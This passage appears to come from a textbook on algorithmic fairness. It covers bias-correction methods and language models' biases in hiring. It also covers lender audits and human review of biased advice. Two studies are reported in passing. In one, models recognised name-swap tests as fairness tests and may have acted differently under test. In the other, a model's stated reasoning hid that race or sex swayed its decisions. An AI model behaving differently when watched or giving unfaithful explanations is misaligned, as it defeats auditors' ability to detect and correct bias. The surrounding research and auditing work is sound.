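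Worst-group training does not reward leveling down, because raising the better-served group's loss does not reduce the largest loss. But it does not prevent leveling down either, because it scores group losses of 0.15 and 0.05 the same as losses of 0.15 and 0.15. A developer should therefore also compare average losses.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it assumes about the labels | Protected attribute in development | Protected attribute at decision time |
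|---|---|---|---|
| Better target | The new label measures the right thing equally well in each group | To check the result | No |
| More cases | The new labels are correct | To find whom to add | No |
| Reweighing | Group differences in the labels should not carry over | For all training examples | No |
| Fairness constraint | Correct, though a limit on approval rates does not itself use them | For all training examples | No |
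| Worst-group training | Correct in every group | For all training examples | No |
| Last-layer retraining | Correct in the balanced set | For the balanced set | No |
| Separate thresholds | Correct in the data that set the thresholds | For those data | Yes |

Developers who don't record the protected attribute at all can still choose a better target, but they can't easily check whether it helped. Last-layer retraining may suit developers who can ask a few people for this information but not everyone in the training data.

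### How the methods compare

Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on separate thresholds. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons were unfair. A new method might look better because it started from a more accurate model, or because it allowed a small gap while the thresholds had to produce exact equality.

To correct for the different starting models, they took each model produced by a fairness method and chose the group thresholds that maximized its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how accurate the underlying scores are, so models with and without fairness constraints can be compared. They also worked out how to set thresholds that allow a chosen gap between groups.

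They then trained about 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million people each. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance from survey data. For each main dataset they trained 1,000 models, trying 50 settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two racial groups in true positive or false positive rates.

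In every test, they gave separate thresholds to the single model with the most accurate scores, and it matched or beat all the other models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues' method was among the best of the others, but training with it took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model. Methods that changed the data before training did worse, although the study did not include reweighing.

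This is strong evidence for a simple approach, but the study covered only data in tables and judged methods only by error rates, taking the recorded labels as correct. The winning method, separate thresholds, also had the advantage of using each person's race at the moment of decision, so a lender that may not do this cannot use it. Fairness methods did produce the model with the most accurate scores on three of the five main datasets, possibly because they use more computing power.

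The choice of dataset also matters. Bantilan tested several methods on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and found that foreign workers were 20 percentage points less likely to have a good credit rating. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. Cruz and Hardt left this dataset out because it is small, dates from the 1970s, and does not let researchers determine applicants' sex accurately.

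Kirichenko and colleagues compared ordinary training, worst-group training and last-layer retraining on images and text. The table shows the lowest group accuracy for each method, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Blond hair | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
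| Whether sentences contradict each other | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| Toxic online comments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

In the comments task, the groups depended on whether a comment was toxic and which people it mentioned, such as women, Muslims or Black people. Last-layer retraining did about as well as worst-group training even though it needed far less information about groups.

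Last-layer retraining adds more mistakes than is obvious from the averages. Among 10,000 people like those in the hair-colour data, about 85 are blond men. If they are the worst-served group under ordinary training, the model misclassifies 45 of them, and retraining the last layer reduces this to 10 at most. But the total number of mistakes rises from 470 to 870. This hardly matters for hair colour, but in a medical use the hospital would have to compare the harm from each kind of mistake.

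Later results for balanced data are less encouraging. In the 2025 study by Alloula and colleagues, changing a group's share of the fine-tuning data often had little effect. The results may differ because Kirichenko and colleagues balanced combinations of group and label, which breaks a misleading link between the two, whereas changing only a group's share can leave that link in place. In the hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, resampling produced only apparent parity, which is another reason to be cautious about such comparisons.

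### Moving to a new hospital or population

A correction that works on the original data may fail elsewhere, depending on what has changed. Suppose the bank uses equalised odds, and the share of group A that repays falls from 83% to 50%. If the records of creditworthy people and of defaulters look the same as before, the model will still approve 82% of creditworthy people and 45% of defaulters in both groups. The error rates stay equal, but the gap in approval rates grows from 3 percentage points to 9. The share of approved people in group A who repay falls from 90% to 64%, and the bank loses 300 on that group, so it would have to set new thresholds.

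Worst-group training offers some protection when only the mix of groups changes, because average accuracy across the groups can never be lower than accuracy for the worst-served group. In the hair-colour task, the model that Sagawa and colleagues trained this way with a strong penalty would classify at least about 87% of people correctly for any mix of the four groups. The ordinary model with the same penalty could drop to 38%. The groups combine sex and hair colour, so the protection also covers a change in how common blond hair is among men or women, but it does not extend to new kinds of photograph.

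Images often differ when a model is used at a new hospital. Kirichenko and colleagues cite research in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal markers that particular hospitals placed in their X-rays. A decision threshold chosen on images with such a marker can't correct for its absence.

Suppose the scores of ill patients are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9 in group A and between 0.3 and 0.8 in group B. With a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B, the model detects 80% of ill patients in each group. At the new hospital, a marker that used to appear mainly in group B's X-rays is missing, and all of group B's scores fall by 0.1. With the same thresholds, the model now detects 80% of ill patients in group A but only 60% in group B.

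The best achievable result can also differ between populations. Than points out that the trade-off between equality and average error depends on how hard each group is to predict. In the earlier example, the bank avoided this trade-off by checking payslips. If it opens a branch where few members of the hard-to-predict group have payslips, the trade-off returns, even with the same staff and model.

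Developers can use local data to repeat some corrections, such as last-layer retraining, which needs little computing power. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a large image model in minutes on a single graphics processor. However, this method corrects only the misleading patterns that do not hold in the new, balanced data. When they used images with random backgrounds to make a model rely less on backgrounds, it became better at recognising objects in unfamiliar settings. Accuracy improved only slightly on another collection, where the background was not the main difference. A hospital that wants to correct for its own scanners therefore needs correctly labelled images from those scanners, including both ill and healthy patients from each group.

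## Language models that judge people

The corrections to data, training and thresholds described so far mostly suit a developer who builds a model for one decision. An employer can instead give résumés to a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, and ask which applicants to interview.

### How they differ from a model trained for one decision

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Its associations about applicants come from what people have written, rather than from labels showing who repaid a loan or did a job well. Developers then adjust the model using people's or another model's ratings of its answers.

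Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues argue in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) that these adjustments remove some prejudices but miss others. Developers know that the web contains openly racist text, so they filter it out and train the model not to produce it. Subtler material, such as parodies of how Black Americans speak, can get through because few people are looking for it.

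The employer usually can't reweigh the web data the model learned from or add a fairness constraint to training that has already finished. It controls the prompt (the instructions and documents it gives the model) and how it uses the answers. If the developer has published the weights, the employer can also change those or the model's internal calculations.

### Names on identical applications

Researchers have long tested employers by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The same design works for language models, and nobody needs to know who would do the job well, because both applicants have the same qualifications.

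Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of matched profiles for real job advertisements and asked whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. Only pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

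The other thirteen models, all from 2024 or later, showed no clear gap or a preference for Black names of up to 3.0 points. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' adjustments after pretraining caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

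The direction of the bias can also depend on what the employer asks the model. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them fairly old, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. All five models gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%, or roughly $600 to $1,700 on a salary of $60,000. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

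Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions contained words like "decisive" and the female versions words like "empathetic". Where Keita and colleagues could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, that effect explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. An employer that used language models to choose interviewees and suggest pay might therefore favour women for interviews and men for pay.

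There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes research on Indian names as thin and mixed. One study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often. Another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, sex or region.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on lending and emergency medicine as well as hiring. They varied only the names in twelve résumés, twelve credit files and twelve descriptions of emergency patients. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked cases in groups of four.

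This gave 36 planned comparisons between White names and those of other groups. With 36 independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is an 84% chance of at least one false positive, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the differences remained significant, including a slight advantage for Black names in résumé ratings, of 0.05 on the five-point scale. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was about 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

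A concern is that models may recognise such tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among applications of differing quality. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no clear effect of race.

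This is good evidence that names don't have large effects in these models under simple prompts. The evidence is weaker for loans and emergency patients than for jobs, because those rankings were too imprecise to rule out small effects. Twelve cases of each kind also cover only a small part of the range of cases a bank or hospital handles.

### Realistic hiring prompts

Simple prompts may hide gaps between groups that appear in real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with short hiring prompts that included a warning against discrimination, and found gaps close to zero, as earlier studies had. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

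Adding details about Meta to the prompt widened the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small, even though the warning was still there. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

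Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The language about diversity from Meta's careers page does not seem to explain the gaps, which were about the same size after the researchers deleted it. An employer cannot regard these preferences as a measured correction for past discrimination, because they appear and disappear with details unrelated to it.

An employer who read only the models' written reasoning would not have noticed the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or sex, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

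These models are older than the ones Vohra and Ravikiran tested, so newer models may not have the same problem. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results don't show that the problem is gone.

### Dialect and implicit associations

Dialect, like a name, can be a clue to a person's background. Hofmann and colleagues studied African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. They gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in either this dialect or standard American English and asked about the writer without mentioning race. In one pair of texts, both writers describe waking from a bad dream, but one begins "I be so happy" and the other begins "I am so happy".

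The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of speakers of African American English to death rather than life imprisonment, compared with 22.8% of speakers of standard English. No court decides cases like this, so the figures show prejudice in the models but don't measure how much harm it would do in practice.

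The same models could be complimentary when asked directly about African Americans. GPT-4's strongest associations then included "passionate" and "intelligent", but text in African American English brought out "suspicious" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. GPT-3.5 expressed much more favourable stereotypes when asked directly, but the stereotypes triggered by dialect had not changed significantly. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

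Psychologists use the term implicit association for a link that appears in people's responses even though they would not endorse it. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to language models. According to Keita and colleagues, it found that models which pass explicit tests still show stereotypes when they compare two candidates. For example, a model might deny that women are worse leaders but usually pick the man when asked which of two similar people should run a team.

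Side-by-side comparison can also increase dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning but were in different dialects. All three models rated the versions in African American English less favourably on most traits. The differences were mostly small or moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, but generally grew when they rated both together. In DeepSeek-V3, they grew by about half on average. Naming the dialects in a side-by-side comparison often made the differences even larger.

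These three models date from 2024, and rating a tweet differs from choosing an employee. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models using names and found no similar effect of comparison in hiring. But a model that ignores names may still respond to dialect, so an employer who asks applicants for a written answer needs to test for both.

### Changing the prompt, the activations or the weights

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt, for example that race and sex must not affect the decision. This needs no access to the model's weights, but Karvonen and Marks found that it can fail when other parts of the prompt change.

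Another method works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. Researchers run the model on many texts about members of one group, and on similar texts about members of another, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that tracks the difference between the groups. If u is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, and v is an activation, then v·u measures how far v lies along it. Karvonen and Marks replace this quantity with b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

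v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the average is 3 for White-named applicants and 1 for Black-named ones, so b is 2. The method subtracts 2.6 from an activation that measures 4.6 and adds 1.5 to one that measures 0.5. Both then measure 2, so later calculations can't use this direction to tell the applicants apart. The rest of the activation stays the same.

Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex at every layer of four models with published weights. This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. They found the directions using artificial texts, but the method also worked on real résumés in which the only clue to race was a college such as Morehouse, where most students are Black.

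The drop in general knowledge test scores varied by model. Mistral Small's score fell only from 79.9% to 79.8%, but that of the smaller of two Gemma-3 models fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. Jones and Glocker proved that removing group information can also remove information relevant to the prediction. This is not a concern when researchers assign names at random, because the names then carry no information about ability. It is a concern with an applicant's real college, which is a proxy for race but also part of the applicant's education.

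Developers can also add a direction instead of neutralising one, a method called steering. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models tended to continue African American English text in standard English. Adding a direction towards the dialect made the continuations match it more often. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, and the models remained largely fluent in standard English. This helps people who want a model to write as they do, but the study did not test whether steering makes a model's decisions about them fairer.

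The remaining option is to change the weights. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both tweets in a pair the scores it had given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap between their scores for about half of the twelve traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight.

### Does reducing one bias make others worse?

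Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four bias-mitigation techniques on ten models. Each time, they targeted one kind of stereotype (race, religion, gender or profession) and then measured all four kinds using StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, each with three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the choices are that he doesn't speak English, that he went to college and is a teacher, or that dogs have funny tails.

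The stereotype score S is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score C is the percentage in which it finds at least one of the two sensible continuations more probable than the irrelevant one. The overall score combines them:

overall score = C × min(S, 100 − S)/50

If C is 90 and S is 60, the overall score is 72. If a correction lowers S to 52 and C to 70, the overall score drops to 67, even though the model prefers stereotypes less often.

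| Technique | What it changes | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype | 45% |
| Projection in one layer | Removes the group direction from the second-to-last layer | 35% |
| Projection in five layers | Removes it from each of the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Weight editing | Adjusts some weights so that the stereotype and its opposite become equally probable | 72.5% |

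Weight editing uses small extra networks to calculate changes to the model's weights, and the training of these networks also penalises changes to the probabilities of irrelevant continuations. This method lowered the stereotype score most often but was the least predictable, and in one case coherence fell by more than 20%.

The overall score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. For stereotypes the researchers had not targeted, the overall score worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements. Targeting race, for example, lowered the average overall score by 1.7 points for race and by 3.2 for profession.

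Chand and colleagues suggest that the models represent these categories in overlapping ways, so a change to one disturbs the others. This is plausible, but their conclusion that every correction involves a trade-off goes too far. If 31.5% of the 480 measurements became worse, that is about 151 cases across 160 experiments, so at least nine experiments did not significantly harm any other category. The no-free-lunch theorems, from which the paper takes its title, don't support the conclusion either. They concern averages over all possible problems and imply nothing about whether reducing one stereotype must increase another.

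The models were also small, with between 1 and 7 billion weights, and the smaller ones tended to lose more coherence. Critics have questioned whether all the "stereotypes" in StereoSet are harmful, and the researchers used only 78 examples about religion, so a single changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points. Above all, a model's preference between two sentences about a neighbour does not show how it would make decisions about a person.

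Karvonen and Marks had better results with a similar method, perhaps because they set v·u to the midpoint between the groups. Chand and colleagues removed the group direction entirely, which sets v·u to zero. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, it worked in two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also used larger models and measured hiring decisions directly. But they looked only at race and sex, so they could have missed harm to other groups.

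A different method also did well on StereoSet. In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) look for words that make a model strongly expect one group, such as "nurturing" for gender. They then calculate which of the numbers entering the model's final layer contribute most to that expectation, and fix those at a constant value. In three widely used models, this reduced bias while preserving overall performance. So corrections don't always do the kind of damage that Chand and colleagues found, but the employer has to test each one for it, on groups other than the one it was meant to help.

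### Order effects

The order of a list can also change a model's answer. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that this is mathematically inevitable in most language models because each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If a prompt lists four candidates, the model processes the first without information about the others, and the fourth with information about all of them.

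Within a layer, each token divides its attention between itself and the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1. Wu and colleagues add up the attention each position receives. If four tokens each spread their attention evenly, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and the last receives 0.25. The researchers claim to prove that earlier positions always receive more attention, and infer that early information has an advantage.

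The claim does not always hold. Suppose that, in a text of three tokens, the second gives 90% of its attention to itself and the third gives 90% to the second. The second token then receives total attention of 1.8, and the first receives at most 1.2. More attention also doesn't necessarily lead to a better result, because the model might be attending to a candidate's weaknesses.

The main theorem states only that some reordering of some input changes some output. It assumes that the model's output depends on position as well as content, and this assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. Any useful language model meets that condition, because it has to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The theorem does not prove that a model must rank equally good candidates differently when their order changes, or that the candidate listed first will benefit.

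Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models do this. Wu and colleagues gave twelve older models questions that followed an irrelevant number. The models' estimates shifted towards that number, and the shift was larger the earlier the number appeared. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 on average. That was about twice the largest effect of race or ethnicity, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

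An order effect depends on people's positions in the list, not on who they are, so it is not in itself discrimination against a group. Suppose a model compares two equally good candidates, one from group A and one from group B, and picks the one listed first 55% of the time. If the order is random, each group wins half of the comparisons. But if the employer lists candidates by the date they applied, and this puts the candidate from group A first in 80% of pairs, group A wins 53% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45), even if the model has no information about anyone's group.

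Wu and colleagues also prove that removing order effects exactly, by averaging the model's answers over every possible order, takes an impractical amount of computing. The number of orders grows from 24 for four candidates to more than 3.6 million for ten. Averaging over k random orders takes much less computing and corrects the effects approximately. It leaves a typical error of at most 0.5/√k in a probability, which is 5 percentage points for 100 orders and 1 point for 2,500.

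An employer may not need that many orders. If being first adds a fixed amount to a candidate's score, four orders are enough for four candidates, provided each appears once in every position. A single random order stops the list from systematically favouring a group, though individual candidates can still be lucky or unlucky. The employer could also have the model score each candidate in a separate request, so that there is no list.

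## Testing and supervising models in high-stakes use

An organisation that corrects a model must check whether the correction worked, and someone needs the power to stop the model if it didn't. American lenders have decades of practice at this. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how lenders test models for discrimination. All the interviewees who worked at lenders covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for the testing, but the tests varied widely. Their accounts help show what could happen to the bank's credit model between proposal and retirement.

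### Whether to use a model at all

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that whether to automate a decision at all should be settled before comparing how a model treats different groups. For example, making facial analysis equally accurate for every race does not address objections to its use for oppression. The chapter also rejects the defence that human minds are just as hard to inspect as models. Lenders rarely leave a decision to one person's judgement. Their procedures require reasons and let applicants challenge mistakes, so lenders should compare a model with that whole process.

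The proposal should also state which errors do the most harm, and to whom. The bank's 80% threshold considers only its own money, since a repaid loan earns it 1 and a default loses it 4. Suppose a repaid loan is also worth h to the borrower, and a default costs the borrower d. Lending then does more good than harm if the chance of repayment is above

(4 + d)/(5 + h + d)

If h is 1 and d is 0, the threshold falls to 67%. If the borrower also loses 2 in a default, so that d is 2, the threshold is 75%. A hospital must weigh missed illnesses against false alarms in the same way. Managers can still drop the proposal at little expense at this point.

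Many lenders next give the model a risk rating, which determines how thoroughly they test it. Models that approve loans or set prices get the most testing. Reviewers then check the model's features. According to one former regulator, lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists. A model may not use red features, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones are clearly connected to creditworthiness. Reviewers can stop an obvious proxy for a person's group before it enters the model, but they can miss features that reveal the group only in combination.

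### Auditing by group and by combination of groups

An audit of the finished model usually starts with approval rates. The bank's model approves 500 of the 600 people in group A (83%) and 250 of the 400 in group B (62.5%), a ratio of 0.75. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Some lenders also divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. For this model, that is 8.3/17.3 = 0.48. Neither figure depends on who would have repaid, so the audit has to compare error rates as well.

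One lender in the interviews uses a weaker test. It compares the default rate a model predicts for each group with that group's past default rate, and considers the risk low if the model doesn't widen the difference between groups. The bank's model would pass this test because it is calibrated in both groups, even though its false negative rates are unequal.

Auditing one attribute at a time can miss large gaps. Suppose a model evaluates equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women. Its error rate is 5% for White men and Black women, and 15% for White women and Black men. The error rate is then 10% for men, for women, for White applicants and for Black applicants, so only an audit of race and gender combined would find the gap.

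The difficulty with combinations is that they are small. If a model makes 5 errors among 50 people, the measured rate p is 10%, but luck has a large effect on it. A standard formula for a 95% confidence interval with n people is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

If a model makes 5 errors among 50 people, its error rate is 10%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval from 4% to 21%. With 500 errors among 5,000 people, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 9.2% and 10.9%.

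Suppose an audit finds five errors among 50 people from one group, and the error rate for everybody else is 5%. The group's error rate appears to be twice as high, but a group that size with a true rate of 5% would have five or more errors about 10% of the time. The auditor can't conclude that the rates are equal either, because the group's true rate could be 20%. The audit would need about 200 people from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 10%.

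One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders have to test a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, or 14 combinations. Splitting each combination into five age bands would make 70. An audit of 3,500 applicants would then have an average of 50 people per combination, and 70 tests at the 5% level would produce three or four false alarms on average even if there were no real gaps. Auditors can combine several years of data, or treat a gap in a small group as a reason to collect more cases.

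For loans other than mortgages, American lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race. Many estimate it from surname and address, which can make gaps in approval rates look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have approval rates of 80% and 60%, and the estimate classifies 80% of each group correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to approval, the measured rates will be 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20.

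Some lenders do much less. One engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators were satisfied with that. A lawyer at a bank said it often did not test models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change as a result.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

If the audit finds a gap, the bank can look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same purpose about as well but disadvantages a protected group less. Such a model may exist because many models can be about equally accurate but wrong about different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains this property, called model multiplicity.

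Suppose a bank must choose between two models for assessing 1,000 applicants, each of whom belongs to group A or group B. Each model is wrong about 100 applicants. Both are wrong about the same 60, and each is also wrong about 40 whom the other gets right. If 30 of the first model's 40 belong to group B, but only 10 of the second's do, the second model makes 20 fewer mistakes about group B and 20 more about group A. Since the models are equally accurate overall, the bank can't defend choosing the first by saying that accuracy required it.

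Training involves chance, so repeating it can produce different models. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much repeated training helps in finding a less discriminatory model. They used public data on income, employment and mortgages, with three common learning methods. They trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples of 3,000 people.

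The gap in selection rates between groups often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5 points. Choosing the model with the smallest gap therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was one method on the mortgage data, where that choice might have reduced accuracy by about 5%. But searching for the model with the smallest gap would narrow a lender's gap by less than 20 points, because without the search the lender would probably have picked a typical model rather than the worst.

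Most of the reduction in the gap came from the early models. After about 60, each new one reduced it by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. The gains shrink because, if n models come from the same random process, the next one has at most a 1 in (n + 1) chance of beating them all, which is 1 in 61 after 60 models. If the smallest gap so far is 6 points, one more model will then reduce it by at most about 0.1 points on average. Hays and colleagues propose a stricter version of this calculation, which a lender could show to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

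The smallest measured gap may also be partly due to luck. Suppose 60 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the bank tests each on a different sample of 500 people per group. The smallest measured gap would typically be about 3 points. The bank should therefore test its chosen model again on people whose data was not used in the search. Real lenders have far more data than 3,000 records, so Hays and colleagues expect retraining to produce less variation for them.

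Most of the lenders interviewed searched for fairer models by removing one feature at a time and retraining. One engineer called this an old method that no longer works. A few lenders trained thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

Others accepted no loss of performance. One supplier found this inconsistent, because lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. If lenders accept a loss that size as a model ages, it is hard to see why a smaller loss should rule out a fairer model.

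Many lenders also keep protected attributes from the people who build the models, because they fear that using them would break the law. One engineer said developers could be told to change a model without seeing what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its developers an automatic bias test but limits how often they can use it, because running it enough times would indirectly reveal the protected attributes.

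The team that tests for discrimination usually can't stop a launch. An executive can reject its advice and accept the legal risk. Regulators have more power, because they can examine a lender without waiting for a complaint, tell it to fix a problem, and take formal action if it doesn't. Interviewees said these examinations influenced them more than the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the main American consumer finance regulator narrowed its rules on discrimination.

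### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Once the model is in use, the bank can let it abstain, which means passing cases it is unsure about to a loan officer. This usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate on average, but the benefit may not reach every group:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model decides every case | 810 of 900 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
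| Correct when it decides only confident cases | 700 of 720 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 740 of 780 (95%) |

In this example, the model assigns high confidence to many of its wrong predictions about group B, so abstaining doesn't remove them. If loan officers are right about 85% of the cases they receive, final accuracy rises to 95% in group A and 74% in group B, but the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 21.

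In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found across five image and text datasets that letting a model abstain can widen accuracy gaps between groups. When a model that judged whether sentences contradict each other answered only half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When a model recognised hair colour, its accuracy for the worst-served group fell as it abstained more.

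Jones and colleagues' medical example concerned fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis because they may not have received treatment yet. Letting the model abstain when unsure improved accuracy for every group when the researchers first trained it to reduce errors on the group where it performed worst.

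People with short credit histories may also get uncertain scores more often. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that abstention could then give some groups slower decisions that depend more on the individual loan officer. They suggest showing the officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. They argue this is legally safer in the UK but acknowledge that it may not improve decisions.

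The bank also has to choose a suitable measure of uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which for a predicted chance p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The bank should review applicants whose scores are near its approval threshold of 80%, rather than those whose scores have high entropy. Entropy is highest, at 1, when the score is 50%, so reviewing every case with an entropy above 0.9 would send officers applicants with scores between about 32% and 68%. These are all refusals, and few are close calls. Applicants who score 79% or 81% have an entropy of only about 0.7 and would get no review, although a small change in their score would reverse the decision.

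### Do reviewers correct biased recommendations?

Abstention and many other safeguards depend on people noticing a model's mistakes. In the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors corrected little of the model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do notice, using 528 participants recruited online, who made 1,526 usable decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

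For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations chose more White than non-White candidates about 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Participants also followed milder biases closely. The recommendations influenced even some participants who rated them as poor.

The candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the recommendations without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment therefore tests how bias spreads to choices between similar candidates better than it tests whether reviewers notice bad advice. Taking a test of unconscious bias first seemed to increase the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%, but none of the direct comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant, so it is weak evidence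 for bias training.

Professionals did not reliably correct bias either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 bankers and human resources staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from a model that ignored sex and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind of model it was and showed on screen how much each characteristic counted.

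Without advice, participants slightly favoured women. The fair model's advice removed this preference, while the other model's advice turned it into a preference for men. Participants were equally likely to follow either model, but they followed neither very closely, and their own preferences influenced their choices just as much with advice as without it. Making the model fairer therefore helped, but did not remove the participants' own biases. In later interviews, participants said they wanted more guidance on when to overrule a model.

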